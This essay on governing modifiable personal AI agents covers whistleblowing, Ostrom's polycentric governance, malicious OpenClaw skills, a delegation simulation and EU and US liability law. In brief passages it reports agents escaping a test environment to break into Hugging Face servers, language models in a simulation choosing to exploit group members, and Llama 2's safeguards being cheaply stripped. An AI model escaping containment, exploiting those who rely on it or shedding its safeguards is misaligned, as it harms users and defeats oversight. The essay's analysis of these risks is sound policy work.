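Developers also have to pass decisions to the right people inside their own organisations. Suppose an engineer notices that tomorrow's update makes agents too willing to spend money. On the carrier model, any engineer could hold the release without permission, and resuming it would take a second person's approval. But, as at the busy airport, stopping is safe only if someone has planned for it. Holding back an urgent security fix could leave users exposed, so a developer would need a different rule for those fixes.

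A rule like this also depends on people being willing to use it. Weick and Sutcliffe argue that when people keep quiet out of fear, an organisation knows less than it needs to. Managers can discourage people from speaking up without forbidding it. Leveson and colleagues report that before the *Columbia* space shuttle accident, NASA gave shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down the seconds to a construction deadline for the International Space Station. Unlike self-employed aircraft mechanics, who have no manager to fear, specialists at an AI company can lose their jobs.

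OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, became public in October 2026. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details of what the researchers had done.

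The researchers deny mishandling sensitive information, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). Korbak said the reason given for his firing was how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate an incident, disclosed in July, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to ensure AI systems can still be monitored, and the researchers' letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

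These accounts don't settle whether the dismissals were justified. Someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing safety work in good faith, and each side has an interest in how the public sees the case. The researchers also said they feared that communications about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. That could happen even if the dismissals were justified, because staff who don't know exactly what the three did can't tell how to avoid being dismissed themselves. But the letter gives the researchers' impression, and only evidence from the remaining staff could show whether they now raise fewer concerns.

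The Navy's policy of not punishing a mistaken stop would be hard to apply to such a case, because a sailor who wrongly stops a landing only delays the ship a little, whereas a researcher who shares a secret can't take it back. A company therefore needs limits on what its specialists may tell outsiders, much as a user needs limits on what an outside expert may read. It should write those limits down before an investigation starts and name someone who can rule on doubtful cases the same day. Staff who don't trust that person would need someone else to go to, such as an outside body that accepts confidential reports, as NASA does from pilots.

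## Shared rules among many decision-makers

An on-call expert can disable a harmful skill on one shopkeeper's computer. Protecting other users may require the registry, the software project and the model developer to act. Nobody can give orders to all of them, so their rules have to be compatible.

The idea of polycentric governance comes from a dispute about American cities. Reformers in the mid-twentieth century saw the overlapping cities, counties and special districts around a large city as a mess and wanted to merge them. In *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas* (1961), Vincent Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren called the arrangement polycentric, meaning that it had many formally independent centres of decision-making. Such centres form a system only to the extent that they take account of one another. They may do this by competing, by making contracts and cooperating, or by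 using a shared means of settling conflicts.

The parties behind an OpenClaw agent are independent, but they take account of one another only in some ways. For example, Hermes can import an OpenClaw agent's files, but that alone doesn't make anyone responsible for the result.

Vincent Ostrom and colleagues also distinguished between deciding which services people should get and producing those services. After Lakewood, California, was founded in 1954, Los Angeles County expanded its sale of services to small cities. The county sold policing in units of one car on continuous patrol, with supporting services, at a set price. A city could negotiate for extra services, look for another supplier or do the work itself. It could therefore decide how much policing it wanted without running a police department.

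An agent's user could likewise decide how cautious the agent should be and leave the testing to a specialist. But this works only if the buyer can tell whether the service is good. A city can count patrol cars more easily than it can measure safety, and a user who pays for a security scan may not know what it missed.

### What the police studies found

National commissions in the 1960s and 1970s wanted far fewer police departments, and some proposals would have cut the number in metropolitan areas by as much as 90%. *Evaluating the Organization of Service Delivery* (Elinor Ostrom, Parks and Whitaker, 1976) noted that none of the main recommendations cited evidence. In the 80 metropolitan areas it studied, 1,454 agencies patrolled, controlled traffic or investigated crimes. Only 83 organisations, nearly half of them state agencies, did laboratory analysis for these areas. Small departments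 mostly got such services from other organisations.

This left small departments with a larger share of their staff for patrol. Departments with ten or fewer officers assigned almost all of them to patrol, compared with 56% in departments with more than 150. At 10 p.m., a typical department with 5 to 20 officers had between a fifth and a quarter of them on the street, compared with about an eighth in one with more than 150.

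Putting more officers on the street doesn't necessarily make it safer. As evidence about police performance, Elinor Ostrom and colleagues cited their earlier studies, in which small and medium-sized departments did as well as larger ones or better. Some of those comparisons covered only a few departments. Ostrom and Whitaker's *Community Control and Governmental Responsiveness*, for example, compared one big-city department with two neighbourhood-sized ones serving black residents.

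In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, Elinor Ostrom (2009) also reported that the most efficient police agencies produced more from the same resources in areas with many agencies than in areas with few. Efficiency was higher where a few producers supplied radio communication and laboratory analysis. Patrol and laboratory work therefore suited different scales.

Later experience was less encouraging. *Re-Evaluating Community Policing in a Polycentric System* (2016) cites research finding that the widespread adoption of community policing was generally ineffective and often unsustainable, and attributes this to the interplay of federal, state and local law enforcement. This doesn't overturn the earlier findings about small departments, since community policing is a different thing, but it suggests that a good local arrangement can stop working when a more powerful body changes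 the incentives.

For agents, the equivalent of patrol is noticing what one agent does each day. The shopkeeper knows which refunds are normal, and a larger organisation wouldn't know this any better. Searching a skill for hidden malware is more like laboratory work, because it takes rare expertise and the result helps everyone who installs that skill, just as the outside audit of OpenClaw helped users who had never met the auditors. Users should therefore decide what their agents are for and report odd behaviour, while a few specialists test the shared parts.

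The comparison has a weakness, because even a department with five officers has trained police, while most users have no training. A specialist would have to give them a plain explanation as well as a technical report, perhaps a sentence saying that a skill can read their contact list and send it to another computer.

### Eight principles for a shared resource

Elinor Ostrom went on to study common-pool resources, such as fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. It is hard to keep people from using these, and whatever one person takes leaves less for others. Many economists had assumed that users would ruin such a resource unless a government controlled it or someone owned it privately.

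Her team screened more than 500 case studies and collected comparable information on 44 groups of fishers and 47 irrigation systems. She had hoped to identify the specific rules that led to success, but the rules associated with success varied widely from place to place. The team recorded 27 kinds of rule about who could use a resource and 112 about what they could do with it. She then looked for more general features that long-lasting systems shared and failed ones lacked. This produced eight design principles, which she first published in 1990.

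The cases that suggested the principles can't also test them independently. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás therefore reviewed 91 studies by other researchers that had evaluated the principles, directly or indirectly. In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-Based Natural Resource Management* (2010), they concluded that the evidence supported the principles well, though they reworded several. An earlier version, *Design Principles are not Blue Prints, but are They Robust?* (2009), covered 112 studies. Elinor Ostrom reported that two-thirds of the studies in that analysis confirmed that robust systems had most of the principles and failed ones did not. Some researchers who found the principles inadequate had interpreted them very rigidly.

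Baggio, Barnett and Perez-Ibara (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, analysed 69 cases from irrigation, fishing and forestry to see which principles occurred together and which combinations led to social and ecological success. Knowing which combinations work is more useful to anyone designing a new institution than knowing whether each principle helps by itself, since penalties for breaking a rule, for instance, achieve little if nobody checks whether people follow it.

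None of these researchers could randomly assign principles to villages. A village whose residents already trust one another may find it easier both to agree on rules and to look after its fish. Researchers also disagree about what counts as success, because a rule that saves a forest may leave some people who depended on the forest poorer.

Laboratory experiments avoid some of these problems. In one that Elinor Ostrom described, eight people each decided how many tokens to invest in a shared resource. The group would have done best by investing 36 tokens in total, but economic theory predicted that self-interested players would invest 64. Players who couldn't communicate invested even more. When players could talk face to face, they reduced the overuse and earned more, although nobody enforced their promises. The people who publish and install skills are mostly strangers who never talk, so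 a registry starts out closer to the version without communication.

### Applying the principles to ClawHub

Copying a skill from ClawHub, the public registry for OpenClaw skills, leaves just as much for everyone else, unlike taking fish from a fishery. But the work of checking, documenting and hosting shared material is limited, as Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*. A reviewer who spends an hour on a junk skill has an hour less for one that thousands of people might install.

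Researchers at the security company Acronis identified more than 575 malicious OpenClaw skills (Pogorelec, 2026, *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS*). The skills were disguised as useful tools but delivered trojans and programs that steal information or mine cryptocurrency on the victim's computer. Code in a skill can use whatever permissions the user has given the agent, so an agent with access to email makes a better target than one without.

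The count alone doesn't show how much risk a typical user faces. 575 harmful skills would make up 11.5% of a registry of 5,000 but only about 1% of a registry of 50,000. One harmful skill with 10,000 users could do far more damage than hundreds that nobody installed. The count also leaves out any harmful skills that researchers didn't recognise.

The OpenClaw Foundation, the non-profit that houses the project, is the obvious body to set rules for the registry. Its influence over the software is at least as important, because the software's defaults determine what an installed skill can do. But it can't retrain another company's model or prosecute a criminal. The table sets out what Ostrom's principles, in the updated form from her lecture, might require of a registry. The last column lists proposals, not ClawHub's current rules.

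| Principle | In a lasting commons | In a skill registry |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | People know who may use the resource and where it ends | Verified publishers, and a visible line between reviewed and unreviewed skills |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Limits suit the place, and those who benefit more contribute more | Stricter checks for skills that handle money, with heavy publishers helping to review |
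| Collective choice | Most people affected can help change the rules | Users and skill authors vote on matters such as waiting periods |
| Monitoring | Monitors are users or answer to them | Named reviewers check uploads and reports of how installed skills behave |
| Graduated sanctions | Penalties start low and rise for repeat offenders | A warning for a careless mistake, then limits on uploads, then a ban |
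| Conflict resolution | Disputes get a quick, cheap, local hearing | An author can appeal a delisting to someone who didn't decide it |
| Recognition of the right to organise | Government accepts the users' right to make rules | Regulators leave room for registry rules that meet legal minimums |
| Nested layers | Local bodies form part of larger ones | Registries handle their own skills and share a list of harmful ones |

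Graduated sanctions need the most care. A fisher who takes too much usually lives in the village and wants to fish there next year, so a small fine and some embarrassment may be enough. Someone who publishes malware from a new account loses nothing from a warning. A registry should remove suspected malware immediately and keep the mild first penalties for people who make honest mistakes, such as requesting more access than their skill needs.

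The boundary of the resource is also harder to define. OpenClaw agents can edit the skills they use, so a reviewed skill may have changed a week after installation. The registry could take responsibility for only the published version, provided the software notified the user when an agent had changed its copy.

Voting would be easy to abuse, since one attacker can open a thousand accounts, and even honest users can't judge whether a piece of code is safe. A registry could instead ask verified users about their preferences, such as whether they would rather wait two days for new skills so that reviewers have time to examine them, and leave questions about code to reviewers accountable to those users.

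Somebody also has to do the reviewing, and volunteers may tire of it because every user benefits from a careful inspection, including those who contribute nothing. But if one hour of inspection protects 5,000 users, that is less than a second of work per user. No other arrangement in the table offers so much safety for so little work, and the work per user falls as the registry grows.

### The case for a single controller

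The same arithmetic supports giving one developer control of the model, the software and the registry. That developer could pay for expert reviewers once and spread the cost over every user. It could test the parts together and send everyone the same fix, without worrying that an agent's own copy of a skill would override it. If something went wrong, nobody would have to work out which of four organisations had made the decision.

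Central control could also stop users from removing protections. *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues for spreading power over AI more widely, but it also describes how someone removed the safety features from Llama 2 after Meta released it for others to build on. The resulting version was called Llama 2 Uncensored. The chapter cites an estimate from Palisade Research, a non-profit, that training even the biggest Llama 2 model to drop its safeguards cost about $200.

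This is a good reason to let the developer decide about powers that could seriously harm strangers, but a much weaker reason to let the developer decide how a florist handles refunds.

Vincent Ostrom and colleagues made a similar distinction about cities. They accepted that a single metropolitan government, which they nicknamed "Gargantua", suited airports, harbours and imported water, but said it could handle small local matters clumsily. Residents might wait two to three years for a pavement improvement, even if they were paying for it themselves. A developer with hundreds of thousands of users would have a similar problem with a rule that matters to one shop.

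A single controller also spreads its mistakes to everyone. With several registries or software projects, people can compare results, and a project that handles skills badly may lose users to a better one. The open-source insulin systems show that fixes can be shared without a single owner. It is harder to know whether a controller will use its authority for users' benefit once they depend on it.

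### When the threat of leaving works

Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026), in *The Delegation Dilemma*, examine that question with a mathematical model and a simulation. Each agent in the model can act alone or join a group run by one member, the centre. The group has a fixed cost, κ, which its *m* members share equally. Everyone except the centre also loses ℓ per round by giving up direct control. Joining is worthwhile if the saving is at least as large as that loss:

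κ − κ/*m* ≥ ℓ

The centre can exploit a member, which transfers *d* per round from that member to the centre. Members can't leave for *L* rounds. After that, the exploited member notices and leaves with probability α, and the centre has to pay a larger share of the fixed cost. The game continues after each round with probability δ. The centre has no reason to exploit a member if:

αδ<sup>*L*</sup> × κ/[*m*(*m* − 1)] ≥ *d*(1 − δ<sup>*L*</sup>)

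When one member leaves, the centre's share of the fixed cost rises by κ/[*m*(*m* − 1)]. This increase is a sixth of the fixed cost in a group of three, but only 1/870 in a group of 30. Each member of a larger group bears a smaller share of the fixed cost, but its departure matters less to whoever runs the group.

The simulation uses κ = 1, ℓ = 0.6, *d* = 0.4, δ = 0.99, *L* = 5 and α = 1. With these values, a group needs at least three members to be worth joining. In a group of seven, the centre gains an expected 1.96 over five rounds by exploiting one member but loses about 2.26 later, so it is better off not doing so. In a group of eight, the later loss falls to about 1.70, so the centre benefits from exploiting a member. Placing all 30 agents in groups of three to seven requires between five and ten groups.

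Changing one assumption at a time in the formula shows how fragile this protection is:

| Assumption | Largest group in which the threat of leaving works |
|---|---|
| As in the simulation | 7 |
| Exploited members notice and leave half the time | 5 |
| Exploited members notice and leave one time in ten | 2, too small to be worth joining |
| Members can't leave for 20 rounds | 3 |

Users of AI agents may be in the third row. If a developer adjusted its agents to favour its own paid services, few users would be able to tell. Tools that make it easy to move an agent elsewhere, like the one from Hermes, reduce lock-in, which helps even people who stay with OpenClaw. But users also have to notice that they have a reason to leave.

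The formula assumes that nobody replaces a member who leaves, which is unrealistic for a popular product. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues relaxed this assumption in ten simulations of 30 agents, all running on GPT-6 Luna, a small language model. Exploited members always left at the end of a five-round period, but others could replace them, and those who had left might later be able to return. Each simulation lasted 20 periods. Five began with one large group and five with everyone independent.

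| Result | Began as one group | Began independent |
|---|---|---|
| Periods with at least two groups of three to seven | 55 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| Members' rounds spent exploited, after the first period | 52.9% | 42.2% |
| Share of the gains from joining groups that went to centres | 104.4% | 91.9% |

All ten simulations produced several competing groups at some point, but the groups kept growing, exploiting members, losing them and forming again. Some reached 14 members. A share above 100% means that the other members together did worse than if they had all stayed independent.

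The researchers then gave a larger model, GPT-6 Sol, the same decisions without letting its answers affect the simulations. Sol began new exploitation in 41.8% of 1,988 cases, compared with 31.8% for Luna. Even in groups of three to seven, where exploitation shouldn't be worthwhile according to the formula, the rates were 31.5% for Sol and 20.8% for Luna. In cases where only Sol chose to exploit, its explanations mostly focused on how other members would replace those who left. The researchers caution that the reason a model gives may not be what caused its decision.

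The result is worrying for anyone who hopes competition alone will protect users, because members still suffered even though the simulation made detection perfect and departure compulsory. The simulation can't predict how often real companies would exploit their users, because the researchers chose the costs and rewards, and the agents had no laws, reputations or employees to restrain them. The difference between the two starting arrangements comes from only five pairs of runs.

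The simulation raises another problem for anyone who wants several independent checks on an agent. Two safety services with different owners may rely on the same language model, so they could miss the same harmful skill for the same reason.

### How shared rule-making fails

Many decision-makers don't necessarily work well together. In 2019, Keith Carlisle and Rebecca Gruby set out conditions that help polycentric systems, which have several centers of decision-making, to manage natural resources. These include rules that apply across the system, ways for its members to learn from one another, accountability and ways to resolve conflicts. When such conditions are missing, problems can go unaddressed because no authority takes responsibility for them.

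Smog in southern California did that. Pasadena suffered badly from it but covered too small an area to control it. Vincent Ostrom and colleagues explain that no city had much incentive to bear the cost of cleaner air while its neighbours' businesses went on polluting, so each could use the others' inaction to excuse its own. Counties set up pollution control districts, and when those also proved too small, the state took a larger role.

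The parties behind an agent could easily blame one another for a harm without anyone fixing it. Suppose a skill sends a user's contacts to a stranger. The registry's operators say the user approved the installation, and the user says they should have checked the skill. The software project's maintainers say the model should have refused, and the model's developer says it had no way to inspect the code. All four might be right while the skill remains available.

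The parties should agree beforehand who acts first and what happens if that party doesn't act, because deciding who was at fault wouldn't repair anyone's agent. Water managers in southern California, who often went to court over underground supplies, similarly recognised that "no lawsuit ever produced any additional water". Under such an agreement, the registry could have one day to deal with a credible report of malware, after which the software project could block the skill.

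Agreement can also take too long. The informal arrangements that brought more water to southern California worked only when nearly everyone agreed, and each official body then had to approve the result. Such delay may be tolerable for an aqueduct, but a harmful skill can reach thousands of agents in an afternoon. One party therefore needs the power to block a skill temporarily, with the others reviewing the decision afterwards. Having the block expire after a week unless the others renewed it would limit the damage from a mistaken block.

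The strongest party may also be able to bend the rules. Los Angeles built the region's first major aqueduct by itself, then required neighbouring areas that wanted the water to join the city and give up their own local governments. The resentment this caused blocked further projects until the cities created a new water district to organise them more cooperatively.

Model developers have some of the same leverage, since an agent can't work without a model. OpenAI, a model developer, also supports the OpenClaw Foundation. That isn't evidence that OpenAI controls the foundation's decisions, but a foundation that depended heavily on one supporter would find it harder to delist that supporter's skills or publish an embarrassing fault. The foundation could reduce this risk by publishing its funding and excluding supporters from decisions about their own products.

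Formal rules show only some of this power. Tiffany Morrison and colleagues argued in 2019 that research on polycentric governance had paid too little attention to power, and distinguished three types. Power by design is the authority to write the rules. Pragmatic power belongs to the people who apply them, such as a reviewer who chooses which complaints to read first. Framing power is influence over how others understand a problem. For example, a developer that persuades everyone to call drift "user error" may never have to fix it, even if the registry's rules are fair.

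When the parties can't settle a dispute, one of them will probably appeal to a government. Vincent Ostrom and colleagues warned that this moves control away from the people who know the local problem and lets unrelated interests influence the decision. Government is still necessary when a voluntary agreement can't bind someone who profits from breaking it. For example, a registry can ban a publisher of malware but can't stop that publisher from moving to another registry.

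### Single, federated and open arrangements

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, an Australian government report (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), offers a way to decide how much shared rule-making a particular agent needs. It sorts groups of interacting agents by the minimum shared governance that anyone can count on. The examples in the table illustrate these groups for personal agents.

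| Arrangement | Common governance | Who can act | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation governs every agent | That organisation, across the whole system | A company's IT department runs all its agents and approves their skills |
| Federated | Several organisations agree on rules for a shared environment | Each organisation for its own agents, and all of them through the agreed rules | Shops and suppliers let their agents trade in one marketplace |
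| Open | No central authority | Many parties, through public infrastructure and collective action | A personal agent installs strangers' skills and deals with unknown agents |

Each step down the table adds new ways to fail and puts more of the remedies outside the control of whoever runs the agent. A company in the first row can remove a bad skill from all its agents in one afternoon. In the second row, it can remove the skill from its own agents but needs the marketplace's rules to deal with anyone else's, while in the third row it may not know whom to ask about those.

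Reid and colleagues wrote mainly for organisations and did not directly analyse dealings between consumers' agents. Their categories cover separate agents that interact, but a personal agent has a similar problem among its own parts. A user who installs any skill from any source is in something like the open arrangement, even if the agent never interacts with another.

Such a user could move to a singular arrangement by accepting only parts that one developer has approved. This would suit someone who wants a calendar assistant and has no interest in how it works. It would frustrate people who use OpenClaw precisely because they can change it, and it would leave them more exposed to that developer's later decisions.

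A federated arrangement seems better for most users who want to keep adding skills. Registries and software projects could agree on a few minimum rules, such as verifying publishers, sharing a list of harmful skills and acting on reports by a deadline. They could compete on everything else. Users could then switch projects without losing the protection of these rules.

The federation would have no authority over a skill from outside it. The software could still let the user install such a skill, but block its access to payments, contacts and the agent's instruction files until a reviewer had examined it.

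## Who is legally responsible after a modification

A registry that skips its checks, or a software project that ships a careless default, may lose nothing when an agent harms a stranger. Liability, the legal duty to compensate someone for harm, gives developers a reason to use their expertise and users a reason to use their control, because either may have to pay if they don't.

### Charging whoever can prevent harm most cheaply

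The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Suppose a developer could prevent a common payment error with a check that costs ten cents per user, while each user would need an hour to guard against it. A developer that has to pay for such errors has good reason to add the check. If the error comes from a spending cap that only the user can set sensibly, the user should pay.

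This works less well when prevention takes effort from both. Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, modelled the problem for aircraft. Let Π be the probability that no accident happens. It rises with the user's care, *e*, and the manufacturer's care, *q*, which cost them *g*(*e*) and *C*(*q*). An accident causes a loss, *L*, and the manufacturer bears a share of it, *s*. Ideally, each party would add care until one more dollar of it saved only a dollar of expected loss. But each counts only its own share of the loss, so they stop when:

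(1 − *s*)Π<sub>*e*</sub>*L* = *g*′(*e*) for the user

*s*Π<sub>*q*</sub>*L* = *C*′(*q*) for the manufacturer

The user and the manufacturer each weigh what they save by taking slightly more care against what that care costs. Each takes full account of the loss only if it bears all of it, so no split of the loss gives both the right incentive.

For example, suppose a misdirected payment costs $10,000. A check by the developer and a review by the user would each cost $60 and lower the chance of an error by one percentage point, which reduces the expected loss by $100. If the two parties share the loss equally, each would save only $50 by spending $60, so neither takes the precaution. If the developer bears the whole loss, it adds the check, but the user skips the review.

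Courts can do better by considering fault. If users who skipped a reasonable review pay the whole loss, and the developer pays in all other cases, both have reason to spend the $60. But a court then has to find out what each party did and could reasonably have done, which is hard with an agent that has been changing for a year.

### The AI Act and people who change a system

The EU's AI Act mainly assigns safety duties, with the heaviest on providers, and leaves compensation to other laws. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and releases it under its own name, whether or not it charges, according to the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25*. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except in "a personal non-professional activity", according to Springlex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain*. A shopkeeper who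 uses an agent to answer customers is therefore a deployer, but someone who uses one to book family holidays isn't.

Most of these duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The provider must manage the risks, document the system, build in logging and human oversight, and assess the system before release. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

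Article 25 covers what happens when someone changes a system. In the current text, which the European Commission's *Article 25* sets out, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider if it:

- puts its own name on a high-risk system
- makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system that remains high-risk
- changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

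A shopkeeper who tells a general assistant to rank job applicants could therefore become its provider, with duties suited to a company that builds AI systems. The article also requires the original provider to help by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and ways the system fails, and giving access for testing. But the original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may change the system into a high-risk one, so a sentence in the terms of use could leave the shopkeeper with all the duties and without expert help.

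Under the Act, a modification is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. Changes to a learning system that the provider described in advance don't count, much as with the FDA's change control plans. A skill that an agent writes for itself would often be unplanned, but it is unclear who modified the system in that case. The provider designed the agent to change itself, the deployer left that function on, and the agent isn't a legal person. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a June 2026 report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, noted that the AI Office, which helps enforce the Act, was still developing guidelines on substantial modification.

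A separate rule applies to people who modify general-purpose models. The law firm Orrick explains in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that the Act doesn't settle who is responsible after someone fine-tunes one. The Commission's guidelines suggest that the modifier becomes the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

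Few users will reach that threshold. For a model of a given size, training compute is roughly proportional to the amount of text processed. If a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), someone else would have to train it on more than 5 trillion to become a provider. A fine-tuning run on 10 million tokens would use 1/500,000 of that amount, and an edit to an agent's memory uses no training compute. The threshold also doesn't cover dangerous changes that take little compute, such as removing Llama 2's safeguards.

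Many of these duties don't apply yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July, days before the high-risk rules were due to apply. *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives the new dates for those rules. ComplexDiscovery, a legal technology publication, reports that the Act's general start date didn't move. The Slovenian regulator's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* lists what began in December.

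| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and the AI Office's full enforcement role |
| 2 December 2026 | New prohibitions, and transparency duties for older systems that generate content |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems built into other products |

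### Products that keep learning after sale

The EU's new Product Liability Directive may give more help to someone harmed by an agent. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable even if they weren't careless. The injured person has to prove only the damage, the defect and the link between them.

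Software counts as a product whether it runs on the user's computer or on a server, and its developer counts as a manufacturer. A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public can reasonably expect, including under foreseeable misuse. A warning alone doesn't make a defective product safe, so a commercial developer couldn't escape liability just by telling people who can't use a command line not to run its agent.

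The Directive deals with later changes in several ways:

| Source of the defect | Who may be liable |
|---|---|
| Behaviour the product learned after release | The manufacturer that designed it to be able to develop unexpected behaviour |
| An update, or the lack of one | The manufacturer, if updates remain within its control |
| Another company's component | The component's manufacturer, and also the product's manufacturer if it supplied the component or consented to its addition |
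| A substantial modification outside the original manufacturer's control | Whoever made it, if the modified product then reaches the market or enters service |

Manufacturers can usually defend themselves by showing that a defect arose after release. *EU Product Liability Directive 101*, a summary chart, notes that this defence fails if the defect came from software, an update, a missing update or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer keeps control of a product for as long as it can supply updates, which may be years for an agent.

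That control extends only to skills the manufacturer has consented to. A manufacturer doesn't consent to a component merely by making it technically possible to add, recommending a brand or failing to forbid it. A commercial developer would therefore probably be responsible for the skills it ships, but not for one that a user found on a stranger's website. Responsibility is less clear for skills from a registry the developer runs, especially if the agent can install them unprompted.

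If continued learning substantially modifies a product, the Directive treats the product as released when that change happens. An agent installed in November 2026 might therefore come under the new rules after changing enough in 2027. However, a court would first have to decide which of the agent's many small edits, if any, made the modification substantial.

Two limits greatly reduce the Directive's protection for people harmed by OpenClaw agents. The first is that it exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which would probably cover a non-profit foundation that gives its software away. A company that built OpenClaw into a commercial product would be liable for its defects, even if it charged customers nothing. The model's developer could not use the exemption because it sells a service. However, the injured person would have to show that the model itself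 was defective.

The other limit is on the kind of damage. The Directive covers death, injury, damage to property, and lost or corrupted data that nobody used for work. It doesn't cover discrimination, privacy violations or purely financial losses by themselves. A person might have a claim if an agent destroyed their family photos, but not if it sent their savings to the wrong account.

People whose claims do qualify get help with evidence. A court can order a developer to disclose documents, and must presume a defect if the developer fails to comply or if the product lacks logging that the law requires. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person has to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. They don't have to explain how the AI system works, so much of the burden of explanation falls on the developer, who has the expertise.

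For other losses, people have to rely on contracts and national law. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made claims based on fault easier to prove, but later withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports renewed calls for such a law after recent incidents involving AI agents.

### American courts and draft bills

The United States has no general federal law on who pays when an AI agent harms someone, so courts mostly apply state law on contracts, negligence and defective products. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a court let a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer go ahead, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. The ruling didn't decide whether the developer was liable. *AI as a Product* also points out that a chatbot that was safe at launch may become harmful as it learns, which complicates the idea of a fixed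 design.

Federal proposals differ in how much responsibility they would leave with users. The AI LEAD Act would extend liability to deployers who substantially alter or misuse a system. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) explains that a Senate draft, the Trump America AI Act, would impose a duty of care on both developers and deployers. But under a federal policy framework described by The Fulcrum, developers shouldn't be responsible when a third party misuses their tools. Neither approach clearly assigns responsibility when an agent goes wrong without anyone misusing it.

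Other proposals would do more for the injured person. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm from agents, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for states, would allow joint and several liability for everyone from the model's developer onwards. Under that rule, a person owed $10,000 can collect all of it from any one liable party, which then has to recover the others' shares. The injured person doesn't have to work out how much of the harm came from the model and how much from a skill.

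The SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, call it the strongest of three serious bills on frontier AI. It is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

A rule like this would spare victims much of the argument over who changed the agent. Depending on the final wording, it could also hold a model's developer liable for harm caused more by a user's instructions or a skill written by a stranger than by the model. The developer might then refuse to let its model run in agents that users can freely change. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, raises a similar concern that liability without fault could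 curtail open-source development and push AI companies into their customers' markets.

### When aircraft makers stopped being liable

Light aircraft provide the closest natural experiment. American manufacturers could once be sued over any aircraft they had built, even decades earlier. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 ended product liability claims against them for aircraft with fewer than 20 seats that were more than 18 years old. The Act immediately applied to about two-thirds of the general aviation fleet.

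Owners of these aircraft could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer, which gave them more reason to avoid accidents. Manufacturers could not redesign aircraft they had sold 18 years earlier, so their safety work on those aircraft stayed the same. Helland and Tabarrok could therefore study how owners responded to the change without the usual complication that a manufacturer freed from liability would also take less care.

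Helland and Tabarrok used accident and registration records from 1982 to 2003 for 20,000 sampled aircraft to compare those on either side of the 18-year limit before and after the Act, allowing for age, model, year of manufacture and general trends. They estimated in their 2008 working paper that the loss of liability cover reduced an aircraft's annual probability of an accident by about 11%, from a base of 0.74%. The published version, *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), used the same cutoff, and Tabarrok gives its estimate as 13.6% in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013).

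Several checks in the working paper support the result. The fall was almost 12% for aircraft that turned 18 in the years after the Act. When the researchers pretended the Act had passed in 1987, the effect disappeared. Comparing only 17-year-old and 19-year-old aircraft gave a fall of about 15%, though this could have been chance.

Helland and Tabarrok attribute the fall in accidents to moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear the cost. After the Act, owners of the affected aircraft flew 67% fewer hours at night, when accidents are more often fatal, and took about 5% of aircraft out of active use. They were also more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. Modest changes in how much people flew, and how they flew, seem to explain much of the fall in accidents, so the estimate doesn't mean that each hour of flying became 13.6% safer. The evidence on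 night flying is thin because the survey behind it covered only two years after the Act.

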